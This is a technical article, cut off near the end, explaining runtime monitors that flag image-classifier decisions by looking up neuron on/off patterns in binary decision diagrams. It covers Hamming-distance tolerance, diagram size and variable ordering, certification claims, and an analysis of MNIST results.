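# Neuron activation-pattern monitors stored in binary decision diagrams

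## What an activation-pattern monitor does

A neuron activation-pattern monitor runs beside a trained neural network that sorts inputs, usually images, into classes. For each new input, the monitor checks which of the network's internal units are on and which are off. It flags the input if that on/off combination is far from every combination that the training data produced for the predicted class. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed the method in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018). They stored the combinations in binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that represent a set of bit strings by testing one bit at a time and storing identical remaining tests only once.

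The idea came out of research on automated driving by Cheng and Nührenberg at fortiss, a research institute of the state of Bavaria, and Yasuoka at DENSO, a Japanese maker of car parts. One of their test systems picks out the car ahead on a highway. During development, engineers can check such a system's answers against the ground truth, the correct labels in the data. On the road, there are no labels to reveal a wrong answer. In *nn-dependability-kit*, a paper about a safety toolbox for driving networks, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) therefore set the requirement that a dependable system should warn when nothing similar in the training data supports a decision.

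Without ground truth, engineers have to look for errors indirectly. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways to do this: compare the network's answer with data from another sensor, apply domain knowledge such as Newton's laws, check that predictions stay consistent over time, or inspect how the network decides, as activation-pattern monitoring does.

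### Networks and their data

A neuron is a function that multiplies each output of the previous neurons by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. The networks discussed here usually use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), so a positive sum stays unchanged and anything else becomes zero.

Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and a network is a chain of layers. If $g^{(l)}$ is the function that layer $l$ computes, the output of layer $l$ for an input is

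$$f^{(l)}(\text{in}) = g^{(l)}(\dots g^{(2)}(g^{(1)}(\text{in}))).$$

The last layer has one output per class, $v_1$ to $v_C$, and the network's decision is the class with the largest output. There is always a largest output, so a network whose only classes are digits will classify even a photograph of a shoe as a digit.

Engineers set the weights with training data, which are inputs with known labels. They keep separate validation data for choosing settings and test data for measuring the finished system. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. In the 2018 proposal, engineers also use the validation data to help decide how strict the monitor should be. Cheng and colleagues expect these data to follow the same distribution as the inputs in operation, which is a large assumption on a real road.

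### Why the network's own confidence is a poor warning

Most classifiers already come with a number that looks like a warning light. The softmax function turns the outputs of the last layer into shares that add up to one:

$$\sigma(v)_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

People read the largest softmax share as the network's confidence. This number climbs fast because softmax uses exponentials. With two classes, the formula already gives 98% confidence when one raw output exceeds the other by 4. The formula only compares the known classes with one another, so it doesn't measure whether the input resembles the training data.

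In a 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise MNIST digits and then fed them 10,000 images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. About 4,000 of these images were classified as a digit with a confidence between 0.95 and 1. They concede that using one foreign dataset is not a principled way to test a detector, so the figure illustrates the failure but should not be taken as a general error rate.

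Confidence can still rank digits by how doubtful they are, even where its absolute value means little. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which the tutorial credits with the discovery, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that misclassified digits got an average confidence of 86%, which is misleading if read as a probability of being right. But a correctly classified digit had higher confidence than a misclassified one in 97% of pairings.

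The ranking gets much worse when the inputs are unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image models with several scores computed from the final outputs, including softmax confidence. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, these scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A second source of evidence, based on how the network arrived at its answer, could therefore help.

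### The activation pattern

Choose one layer of the network, the monitored layer, and let $v_1, \dots, v_d$ be the outputs of its $d$ neurons for some input. The activation pattern of that input is the string of bits

$$\text{pat}(f^{(l)}(\text{in})) = (p(v_1), \dots, p(v_d)), \qquad p(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Four neurons with outputs 0, 2.3, 0.1 and 0 would give the pattern 0110. Both 2.3 and 0.1 become 1, so the pattern shows which neurons responded but not how strongly. Zero is the natural threshold for ReLU neurons because the ReLU itself cuts off there, but the definition works with any other threshold.

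Each bit in an activation pattern is meant to show whether the network has detected a feature. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, June 2018), a forerunner of the monitor, interprets an active ReLU neuron this way. Under this interpretation, a pattern in a late layer records which features are present in the image. The paper uses the on/off combinations to measure how thoroughly a set of inputs exercises a network. A monitor stores these combinations and consults them later.

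This reading also explains the choice of layer. Neurons near the input of an image network tend to respond to small local details, which appear in images of every class. Cheng and colleagues monitor layers close to the output because such layers generally represent high-level features, and they cite work on interpreting neural networks in support. This assumption is reasonable, but in both of their experiments on public image collections they monitored only the last layer before the output layer, so the results offer no comparison with earlier layers. According to the tutorial, published five years later, the choice of layer was still mostly unsettled for the monitoring methods it covered.

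### Four steps from training to flag

The first step is ordinary training. The monitor makes no demands on it and changes none of the weights.

In the second step, engineers run the training data through the finished network once more. Whenever the network classifies an input correctly, they add its activation pattern to a set that belongs to that class. Write $T_c$ for the training inputs with the true label $c$. The recorded patterns for class $c$ are then

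$$Z_c^0 = \{\text{pat}(f^{(l)}(\text{in})) \mid \text{in} \in T_c \text{ and the network's decision is } c\}.$$

The monitor does not store patterns from training inputs that the network misclassifies. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a misclassified image probably produces neuron activations unlike those of the rest of its class, so storing them would make the monitor accept errors. They tested this exclusion on a related monitor that stores ranges of neuron values instead of bits. Across 54 test scenarios, dropping the misclassified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77. The average precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding, although a statistical test found it slightly worse. The gain is small, perhaps because so few images are dropped. One of their networks misclassified just 127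 of its 50,000 training images. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, instead recorded both correct and wrong classifications.

The third step enlarges each set. The need for it is a matter of counting. A layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ possible patterns, roughly 10 to the power of 77 (a calculation), while 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them. A monitor that accepted only exact repeats could end up flagging a great many ordinary inputs. So the engineers also accept patterns that differ slightly from a recorded one. The measure of difference is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns of equal length disagree, and the tolerance γ is the largest distance at which the monitor still accepts a pattern. The formal definition grows the set one round at a time:

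$$Z_c^{\gamma} = Z_c^{\gamma-1} \cup \{p \mid \text{some } p' \in Z_c^{\gamma-1} \text{ differs from } p \text{ in exactly one bit}\}.$$

After γ rounds, the set holds every pattern within Hamming distance γ of a recorded one. Cheng and colleagues call this set the comfort zone of the class, and the monitor consists of one such set per class. Nearly every input looks new when γ is too small, and none does when it is too large. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise γ step by step on the validation data until an input outside the set is likely to be misclassified.

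In the fourth step, during operation, the network classifies a new input, and the monitor computes the input's activation pattern and looks it up in the stored set for the predicted class. If the pattern is missing, the monitor flags the decision. The lookup needs no label, and with a BDD it takes time at most proportional to the number of monitored neurons, however many patterns the set contains. In an example from the 2018 paper, a network classifies a scooter as a car. The monitor flags the decision because the scooter's pattern is not in the stored set for cars, and it can do this even if the softmax confidence for "car" is high.

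The monitor flags an answer but cannot correct it. Cheng and colleagues suggest two uses for the flag. The part of the vehicle that combines data from several sensors could give the camera less weight at that moment, and a development team that receives many flags could take them as a hint that conditions have shifted and the network needs an update.

### What a flag can mean

A flag means that no correctly classified training input of the predicted class produced a pattern within distance γ of the current input's pattern. It does not necessarily mean that the image is strange or the answer is wrong. Since the stored set contains all the recorded patterns, the flag's narrower claim has no statistical error. Cheng and colleagues argue that a report of an unseen pattern is therefore always genuine, and that a guarantee that does not depend on probabilities should be easier to certify for safety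 purposes, because engineers' test data will probably deviate from the real world.

A warning guarantees only that no similar pattern was seen in training for the predicted class, and the same pattern may be stored for another class. If the monitor gives no warning, a similar pattern did occur in training, but this doesn't prove that the images were alike, because two very different images can share a pattern.

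The 2023 tutorial gives two possible explanations for a flagged input's unseen pattern: the input may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the network was trained, or the engineers may have collected too little data of a normal kind. The term "out-of-distribution" is also imprecise. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in stages, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious stage at which the photographs stopped belonging to the original distribution.

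An out-of-distribution input may also fail to produce an unusual pattern. Training pushes a classifier to learn features that separate its own classes, but does not push it to learn other features. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a standard distance measure scored 0.537 at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers did not test activation patterns, but the on/off bits come from features of this sort, so inputs with the same features have the same bits.

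A flag also doesn't show that the network misclassified the input. Networks often classify unusual inputs correctly, and they make mistakes on ordinary ones. To measure the difference between detecting unusual inputs and detecting errors, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejects every foreign image and accepts every familiar one. Even when the foreign images showed classes that the network could not name, so all its answers on them were wrong, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images.

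Researchers have not agreed on whether a pattern monitor is for detecting misclassifications or out-of-distribution inputs. The 2018 paper scored its monitors by how many flagged images the network had misclassified. The 2023 tutorial, which shares its first author, describes the same lookup as a rule for declaring an input out-of-distribution. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) group monitors by whether they check the intended operating conditions, the input's resemblance to the training data, or the model's own behaviour. They discuss the 2018 monitor with the model-behaviour group because its evaluation counted errors. They argue that an anomaly in a network's internal features could come from unusual data or from the network processing normal data incorrectly, and that the signal alone cannot distinguish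 the two. They conclude that anyone who monitors internal features should judge the monitor by whether the network's answers were right.

Judging a monitor as an error detector takes two figures, both of which require labelled data. Flag precision is the share of flagged inputs that the network misclassified. The share of errors caught is the share of all misclassified inputs that the monitor flagged. A monitor can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a monitor that flags only a few blatant errors has high precision but misses most errors. Whether a flag counts as a false alarm depends on the monitor's purpose. If the monitor flags a snow-covered road sign that the network classifies correctly, the flag is a false alarm for someone who wants to catch errors, but a success for someone who wants to know when the car has left the conditions the network was trained for.

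## A three-neuron monitor built by hand

A layer of three neurons has only eight possible activation patterns, so its monitor can be built by hand. Suppose a network classifies photographs of vehicles and an engineer wants the set of stored patterns for the class "truck". She runs five labelled training images through the trained network and writes down the outputs of the three neurons (the numbers are made up).

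| Image | True class | Network's decision | Neuron outputs | Pattern | Recorded for "truck"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | truck | truck | 0, 1.3, 0.7 | 011 | yes |
| B | truck | truck | 2.1, 0, 0.4 | 101 | yes |
| C | truck | truck | 0.8, 0.2, 1.9 | 111 | yes |
| D | truck | truck | 0, 2.6, 0.1 | 011 | already there |
| E | bus | truck | 1.5, 0, 0 | 100 | no |

Image D has different outputs from image A but the same pattern, so it adds no new pattern. Image E is a bus that the network misclassifies as a truck, so the engineer leaves its pattern out. The recorded set is {011, 101, 111}.

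### From patterns to a diagram

The engineer first writes the set as a logical formula over the bits $x_1, x_2, x_3$. A literal is a bit or its negation, and each pattern becomes a conjunction of three literals, one per neuron. The pattern 011 becomes $\lnot x_1 \land x_2 \land x_3$, which is true for 011 and false for the other seven patterns. To take the union of the patterns, she joins the three conjunctions with "or":

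$$f = (\lnot x_1 \land x_2 \land x_3) \lor (x_1 \land \lnot x_2 \land x_3) \lor (x_1 \land x_2 \land x_3).$$

The formula is true for exactly the patterns in the set. Bryant's 1992 survey, *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary-Decision Diagrams*, explains why this translation is useful. The union of two sets is the "or" of their formulas and the intersection is the "and", so a program can build and change a set without listing its members.

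The next step is to build a decision tree. The top node tests $x_1$ and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. Each branch leads to a node that tests $x_2$, and each of the four branches below leads to a node that tests $x_3$. The tree has seven test nodes and eight leaves, one per pattern. Three leaves are labeled "accept" (for 011, 101 and 111) and five are labeled "reject".

Most of the truck tree is repetition. Bryant gives three rules for shrinking it without changing any answer: merge leaves that have the same label, merge nodes that test the same bit and have the same successors, and remove any node whose two branches lead to the same node.

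1. The eight leaves become two, one "accept" and one "reject".
2. Three of the four $x_3$ nodes do the same thing, sending 0 to "reject" and 1 to "accept", so they become one node.
3. The fourth $x_3$ node, which a pattern starting with 00 would reach, sends both values to "reject". The test is pointless and the node goes.
4. After $x_1 = 1$, both branches of the $x_2$ node now lead to the single remaining $x_3$ node, so this $x_2$ node goes too.

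Step 4 becomes possible only after step 2, so a program has to keep applying the rules until none applies. Three tests remain. If $x_1$ is 1, the monitor goes to $x_3$; if it is 0, the monitor tests $x_2$. If $x_2$ is 0, it rejects the pattern; otherwise it goes to $x_3$. It accepts if $x_3$ is 1. So the third neuron and at least one of the other two must be on. Bryant's survey uses this function as its first example.

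In 1986, Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* adopted Lee and Akers's notation for binary decision diagrams and added the restriction that every path must test the bits in the same order. Bryant proved that, with this restriction, each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram for a given order, and any other diagram for the function with that order has more nodes. In papers on activation monitoring, "BDD" means this ordered and reduced kind.

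In practice, programs don't build the full tree, which for 40 neurons would have $2^{40}$ leaves, about a trillion. A program starts from the diagram of a single pattern, a chain with one test per neuron, where the pattern's value leads to the next test and the other value leads to "reject". It then adds the other patterns one by one with an "or" operation that works directly on the diagrams. The operation starts at the top of both diagrams, combines their 0-branches, combines their 1-branches, and keeps a table of the pairs of nodes it has already combined. Because of the table, the number of steps is at most roughly the product of the two diagram sizes. The new pattern's diagram is a chain of $d$ nodes, so adding it takes at most about $d$ times as many steps as the current diagram has nodes.

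The truck set shows that a diagram can get smaller as the set grows. The chain for 011 has three tests. Adding 101 gives a diagram with four, because $x_2$ must be 1 if $x_1$ is 0, and 0 if $x_1$ is 1. Adding 111 makes $x_2$ irrelevant whenever $x_1$ is 1, so the diagram shrinks back to three tests. Since the reduced diagram is unique, the engineer would get the same one if she added the images in any other sequence.

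### Looking up a pattern

To check a new pattern, the monitor starts at the top node and follows the branch for each tested bit until it reaches a leaf. Pattern 001 goes from $x_1$ to $x_2$ to "reject" in two tests. Pattern 101 skips $x_2$ and reaches "accept", also in two. Pattern 011 needs all three tests. No pattern can need more, because every path tests bits in a fixed order and so never repeats one. With $d$ neurons, a lookup takes at most $d$ steps, regardless of how many patterns the set holds.

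A hash table can find an exact match about as fast as a BDD, so lookup speed alone is a weak reason to use a BDD. A BDD is more useful when the monitor has to tolerate small differences. A 40-bit pattern has 820 neighbours that differ from it in one or two bits (40 + 780). With a hash table, the engineer would have to store all of them for each recorded pattern or try them all at each lookup. She could also compare the new pattern with every recorded one, as later monitors that store their patterns in arrays do. A BDD can include the neighbours in advance and still check a new pattern in 40 steps.

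The diagram also gives the number of accepted patterns without listing them. "Reject" counts as 0 and "accept" as 1. Each node's count is the sum of the counts of its two branches, with a branch's count doubled for every bit it skips. For the trucks, the $x_3$ and $x_2$ nodes each have a count of 1. The $x_1$ node gets 1 from the branch to $x_2$ and 2 from the branch that skips it, for the correct total of 3. The formula as printed in 1986 doubled once too often on every branch. Working it through on this diagram gives 16, although three neurons have only eight possible patterns. Adnan Darwiche of UCLA noticed the mistake in 2001, and Bryant corrected it in a footnote to a later edition.

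### Adding the neighbours

Each round of enlargement, from $Z_c^{\gamma-1}$ to $Z_c^{\gamma}$, adds every pattern one bit away from a member of the set. To compute a round on diagrams, Cheng and colleagues use existential quantification, a standard BDD operation that removes a formula's dependence on one bit:

$$\exists x_j f = f|_{x_j=0} \lor f|_{x_j=1}.$$

Here $f|_{x_j=0}$ is the formula with bit $j$ fixed at 0, and $f|_{x_j=1}$ is the formula with bit $j$ fixed at 1. A pattern has one of these values at position $j$ and its copy with that bit flipped has the other, so the pattern satisfies $\exists x_j f$ exactly when at least one of the two is in the set. The operation therefore keeps every old member and adds only each member's neighbour at position $j$. Doing this separately for every position and taking the union gives the old set plus all patterns at Hamming distance 1 from a member.

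The whole construction, Algorithm 1 in the 2018 paper, comes to this:

```
for each class c:
    Z[c][0] = empty set
for each training image:
    if its true label and the network's decision are both c:
        Z[c][0] = or(Z[c][0], encode(pattern))
for each class c:
    for i = 1 to γ:
        Z[c][i] = empty set
        for j = 1 to d:
            Z[c][i] = or(Z[c][i], exists(j, Z[c][i-1]))
return Z[c][γ] for every class c
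```

With 40 neurons and γ = 2, the enlargement takes 80 quantifications and 80 unions per class (a calculation), however many images went in.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the first round with the set {001}. Quantifying over the first bit gives -01, which stands for 001 and 101. The hyphen marks a don't-care bit, which can be 0 or 1. Quantifying over the second bit gives 0-1, which stands for 001 and 011, and quantifying over the third gives 00-, which stands for 001 and 000. The union has four patterns: 001, 101, 011 and 000.

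The second round applies the same operations to these four patterns. It adds 111, 100 and 010, each two bits away from 001, for a total of seven. The third round adds 110, which differs from 001 in all three bits, so the set now contains all eight patterns. The diagram reduces to a single "accept" leaf, and the monitor can no longer flag any input.

The same reasoning works for any number of rounds. A pattern at distance $k$ from the nearest recorded one is added by round $k$, because flipping the $k$ differing bits one at a time reaches it in $k$ steps. It can't be added earlier, because each round adds only patterns one bit flip away from those already in the set.

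Each round has to read from the finished set of the previous round, `Z[c][i-1]`, and write to a new one. Someone programming this from memory might instead quantify over the set that is still being enlarged, and a single round would then accept all eight patterns. Starting from 001, the first bit adds 101, the second adds 011 and 111, and the third adds the remaining four.

### How large the diagram gets

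The size of the diagram for one recorded pattern has an exact formula. During a lookup, the earlier bits matter only through the number of mismatches so far, $k$, so two lookups that reach bit $i$ with the same $k$ can share a node. Bollig and Wegener (1999), in *Asymptotically Optimal Bounds for OBDDs*, cite the general rule that the number of nodes testing bit $i$ equals the number of different functions that can remain after fixing the earlier bits and still depend on bit $i$.

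So the task is to count the combinations of $i$ and $k$ for which the answer is still open.

- If $k$ is above γ, the answer is already "reject", so only $k = 0, 1, \dots, \gamma$ matter.
- To have $k$ mismatches, the lookup must have passed at least $k$ bits, so $i \geq k+1$.
- There are $d-i+1$ bits left, including bit $i$. If even a mismatch at every one of them couldn't push the total above γ, the answer is already "accept". The test is needed only if $k + (d-i+1) > \gamma$, which means $i \leq k + d - \gamma$.

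For each $k$, then, the bits from $k+1$ to $k+d-\gamma$ need a node, and that is always $d-\gamma$ bits. Nodes for the same bit with different $k$ can't merge, because some endings would be acceptable after the smaller number of mismatches and not after the larger. With γ + 1 possible values of $k$, the total is

$$(\gamma+1)(d-\gamma)$$

inner nodes, plus the two leaves. The table gives the calculated values for the example {001} and for one pattern over 40 neurons.

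| γ | Patterns, 3 neurons | Inner nodes, 3 neurons | Patterns, 40 neurons | Inner nodes, 40 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 41 | 78 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 821 | 114 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 10,701 | 148 |

The four nodes for three neurons and γ = 1 are easy to find by hand. One tests $x_1$. Two test $x_2$, one for lookups with no mismatch so far and one for lookups that already have the single allowed mismatch. The last tests $x_3$ for lookups that already have one mismatch. A lookup that reaches $x_3$ with no mismatch needs no test there, because one mismatch is still allowed.

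For a single stored pattern of 40 neurons, raising γ from 0 to 2 multiplies the number of accepted patterns by 821 and the number of nodes by less than three. By calculation, the diagram for such a pattern has at most 420 nodes at any γ.

A monitor stores thousands of patterns per class, so a single mismatch count is no longer enough. The path down the diagram has to reflect the number of mismatches so far between the input and each recorded pattern that could still match. With γ = 2, the count for one pattern can be 0, 1, 2 or too many, so there are three counts at which it can still match. For two recorded patterns there are up to 15 combinations in which at least one can still match, and for three there are up to 63 (calculations). These are upper limits, since many combinations never occur or are equivalent, but the simple formula for one pattern no longer applies.

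Without tolerance, a set of $N$ patterns over $d$ bits needs at most about $d \cdot N$ nodes, because in the worst case the patterns form $N$ chains that share almost no nodes. This gives a bound of 240,000 nodes for 6,000 patterns over 40 neurons. Bollig and Wegener construct sets that need on the order of $d \cdot N$ nodes under every arrangement of the bits. Counting each neighbour as a separate pattern raises the bound for γ = 2 to about 197 million nodes, which is probably far too high because neighbours share so much structure.

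One has to measure a real monitor to find where it falls between these extremes, and the 2018 paper reports no diagram sizes. Cheng and colleagues write that the added patterns don't affect performance, which is true of lookup time but not necessarily of memory or construction time. Quantification combines two restricted versions of the whole diagram, so the time and memory it needs can grow with the square of the diagram's size. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit for BDDs at around 200 bits.

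### The order of the bits

The truck diagram has three nodes if it tests $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$, but four if the last two are swapped. The swapped order needs two different $x_3$ nodes because $x_3 = 1$ is enough for acceptance if $x_1$ was 1, but otherwise $x_2$ must also be 1. Both orders give the same answers and take at most one step per neuron.

The gap between two orders can be much larger than one node. In 1986 Bryant compared two orders for a function that takes three pairs of bits and is true if both bits of at least one pair are 1. If the order keeps the two bits of each pair together, the diagram has 8 nodes, counting the leaves. If it puts the first bits of all the pairs before all the second bits, the diagram has 16. For $n$ pairs, the numbers are $2n+2$ and $2^{n+1}$. By these formulas, 40 neurons in 20 pairs would need 42 nodes with the good order and 2,097,152 with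 the bad one.

Bryant explains this by imagining a machine that reads the bits one at a time. When the two bits of each pair are adjacent, the machine needs to store only whether a complete pair has appeared and what the last bit was. When the pairs are separated, it has to store the entire first half of the bits, because any of them may matter later. A BDD has no memory apart from its nodes, so it needs a separate node for each combination of values the machine might have stored.

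For a circle around a single pattern, acceptance depends only on the number of mismatches and not on where they are, so every variable order gives the same $(\gamma+1)(d-\gamma)$ nodes. The order matters once the engineer takes the union over many recorded patterns.

Finding the best order is hard. Bollig and Wegener (1996) showed in *Improving the variable ordering of OBDDs is NP-complete* that it is NP-complete to decide, given a diagram and a limit $s$, whether some order of the bits gives at most $s$ nodes. A fast general method for this problem would therefore yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Ten years earlier, Bryant had called the ordering problem coNP-complete, a related kind of hardness. The 1996 version is the relevant one for a monitor because it starts from a finished diagram, which is what the engineer has after Algorithm 1.

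Finding even a nearly optimal order is hard in theory. In *On the Existence of Polynomial Time Approximation Schemes for OBDD Minimization*, Sieling showed that no fast algorithm can guarantee a size arbitrarily close to the minimum unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. In *The Nonapproximability of OBDD Minimization*, Sieling (1998) strengthened this result to rule out guarantees within any constant factor, such as at most ten times the minimum size.

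These are worst-case results. In practice, programs use rules of thumb such as sifting, which looks for better positions for the bits and, according to Bollig and Wegener, often gives very good results. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues recommends such reordering before deployment to save memory. In Bryant's experience, a person who understands the problem can usually pick a good order. This probably doesn't carry over well to neural networks. A circuit designer knows which wires belong together, but the numbering of neurons in a trained layer has no particular meaning, so the engineer would have to find out from the data which neurons tend to switch together.

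### What a flag proves

A flag means that no correctly classified training input of the predicted class has a pattern within γ of the new one. After γ rounds, the stored set contains every pattern within γ of a recorded one, and the BDD represents that set exactly, so the lookup for any such pattern ends at "accept".

The monitor therefore never flags a training image that the network classified correctly. Cheng and colleagues call the stored set a sound over-approximation of the inputs seen in training, meaning that it covers all the correctly classified ones and many other inputs. The guarantee doesn't help with those other inputs, because the monitor gives no warning for any of them.

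In the truck monitor, setting γ = 1 enlarges the set of three recorded patterns, 011, 101 and 111, to seven, leaving out only 000. One of the seven is 100, the pattern of image E, the bus that the network misclassified as a truck. The engineer had left that pattern out, but the enlargement added it because it is one bit away from 101. If the same image turns up on the road, the network will misclassify it again and the monitor will give no warning. A realistic monitor needs more than three neurons, but the same problem can occur in a layer of any size. Leaving out the patterns of misclassified images only helps if they are more than γ bits away from every recorded pattern.

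### Does the guarantee make certification easier?

Cheng and colleagues expect a guarantee free of probabilities to ease certification. This expectation has some merit, because an assessor can check the guarantee without assuming anything about how images are distributed. The assessor can also test each diagram exactly, which is possible for few parts of a neural network. Given the network, the training data and the order of the bits, the assessor can rebuild the diagram independently, and since the reduced diagram is unique, the two versions must match node for node.

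But the guarantee holds for every such monitor, including useless ones. It holds for γ = 3 on three neurons, where the monitor accepts everything, and for a network with random weights. An assessor who has verified the guarantee knows that the software matches its definition, but still can't tell whether the monitor is useful.

The contrast with statistical methods is also weaker than it looks, because a monitor based on ordinary distance can provide the same certainty. Suppose a program measures the distance between a new input's neuron outputs and those of every training image, and flags the input if none is closer than a fixed limit. A flag then means with certainty that no training image was that close. The claim is certain because it is about a finite list of training data, and it requires neither bits nor BDDs.

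An assessor would want to know the monitor's precision (the share of flagged inputs that are misclassified) and the share of errors it catches, and both figures are statistical. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they assume that precision stays the same on the road as in validation, provided that the distribution doesn't shift. They also choose γ using validation data. But they object to probabilistic claims on the grounds that test data will probably differ from the real world, and that objection applies to these figures too.

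The proof also assumes that the car's computer produces the same bits as the one on which the engineers built the monitor. If the two machines round differently, a neuron whose sum is extremely close to zero might come out as 1 on one and 0 on the other, so the assessor would have to check the hardware and the numerical software as well.

The 2018 paper names no safety standard and describes no assessment, so its claim about certification is a prediction. Five years later, the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues mentioned ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, only as a way to deal with hardware faults. It concluded that the field still lacked a rigorous approach to developing, verifying and validating monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs.

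## Handwritten digits: choosing the Hamming tolerance

Cheng and colleagues tested their 2018 monitor on the MNIST handwritten digits. Their network begins with two convolutional layers, which slide 5-by-5-pixel filters across the image. The first layer has 40 filters and the second has 20, and a pooling step after each layer keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. Four fully connected ReLU layers follow, with 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons, and then ten outputs, one per digit. The researchers monitored all 40 neurons in the layer directly before the outputs, since a BDD can easily handle 40 bits.

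The network classified 99.34% of the training images and 98.81% of the validation images correctly. With γ = 0, which accepts only exact repeats, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the validation images. With γ = 1 it flagged 2.01%, and with γ = 2 it flagged 0.6%. The share of flagged images that the network had misclassified rose from 10.70% to 21.89% and then to 31.66%.

### The errors that the monitor missed

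Cheng and colleagues don't give the share of errors caught, but their percentages are enough to calculate it. MNIST has 10,000 images outside its training set. If those are the validation images, the network made 119 errors, and at γ = 0 the monitor flagged 766 images, including 82 of the 119 errors. The other two settings also give whole numbers, with 44 errors among 201 flagged images and 19 among 60. A validation set of 5,000 images would not fit, because the 2.01% flagged at one setting would be 100.5 images.

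Wang, Wang and colleagues provide some support for these counts in *Real-time Activation Pattern Monitoring and Uncertainty Characterisation in Image Classification* (2021). They also monitored a final layer of 40 neurons on MNIST, and their accuracies match the 2018 ones to two decimals. They list 9,881 correct and 119 wrong answers on 10,000 test images, though they don't say whether they used the same network.

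The precision figures in the table below come from the 2018 paper, and the other figures are calculations. A false alarm here means a flag on a correctly classified image.

| γ | Flags | Errors among them | Flag precision | Share of errors caught | False alarms (share of correct images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 10.70% | 69% | 684 (6.9%) |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 21.89% | 37% | 157 (1.6%) |
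| 2 | 60 | 19 | 31.66% | 16% | 41 (0.4%) |

Raising γ can only remove flags, because the stored set at a larger γ contains the set at any smaller γ. The share of errors caught therefore can't rise. Precision rises only if false alarms fall by a larger percentage than caught errors. Here, going from γ = 0 to γ = 2 raised precision because it removed 94% of the false alarms but only 77% of the caught errors.

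According to the abstract, the monitors can report a significant portion of misclassifications with a small false-positive rate. Each half of this claim holds at some setting, but there is a trade-off between them. At γ = 0, the monitor catches 69% of the 119 errors but flags one correct image in 14. Raising γ to 2 reduces the false alarms to one correct image in 240, but the monitor then catches only 16% of the errors.

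Cheng and colleagues point out that with γ = 2 the monitor would raise no flag 99.4% of the time if the data in operation resembled the validation data. This leaves few flags to respond to, but the absence of a flag adds little assurance that the network is correct. The error rate among the 9,940 unflagged images is 1.01%, compared with 1.19% for the network without a monitor. With γ = 0, the error rate among unflagged images drops to 0.40%, about a third of the rate without a monitor (calculations).

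The precision at γ = 2 is also uncertain because it is calculated from only 60 flags. If the images are independent, a standard 95% interval for 19 out of 60 runs from about 21% to 44%.

### Error rate at each distance

Subtracting each row of counts from the previous row gives the number of images at each exact distance from the nearest recorded pattern of the predicted class. All figures in this table are calculated.

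| Hamming distance | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,234 | 37 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 565 | 38 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 141 | 25 | 17.7% |
| 3 or more | 60 | 19 | 31.7% |

The error rate rises with Hamming distance, so the activation patterns clearly carry information about whether the network is right. This trend is better evidence for the basic idea than the precision figures alone.

With γ = 2, the monitor treats an exact repeat and an image two bits away the same way, although the table shows that the network is wrong more than 40 times as often at distance two. A monitor could report the distance instead of a yes or no by keeping the diagrams for γ = 0, 1 and 2 and looking up each pattern in them in turn. This would take little extra work, because the construction already produces the sets for γ = 0 and γ = 1 on the way to γ = 2.

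### When to stop enlarging

Cheng and colleagues' rule is to raise γ on labelled validation data until a flag is also likely to mean a misclassification. Training images can't be used to choose γ because a correctly classified training image never triggers a flag, so precision would be 100% at any γ that still produced flags.

The rule is loose because it sets no numerical threshold for "likely". At γ = 2, the setting that Cheng and colleagues discuss for MNIST, the network classified 41 of the 60 flagged images correctly, although a flagged image was about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average image. Cheng and colleagues claim only that the probability of an error is not negligible.

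A more serious weakness is that the rule is based only on precision. On these data, precision improves with each increase in γ, so the rule includes no penalty for making the monitor warn less often. Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by its ability to discard wrong predictions. By that standard, the choice of γ must also account for the errors the monitor misses.

One way to include them is to put a price on each kind of mistake. Suppose that a flag on a wrong answer prevents the harm, and that one missed error costs as much as $r$ false alarms. The total cost, measured in false alarms, is then

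$$\text{cost} = r \times \text{missed errors} + \text{false alarms}.$$

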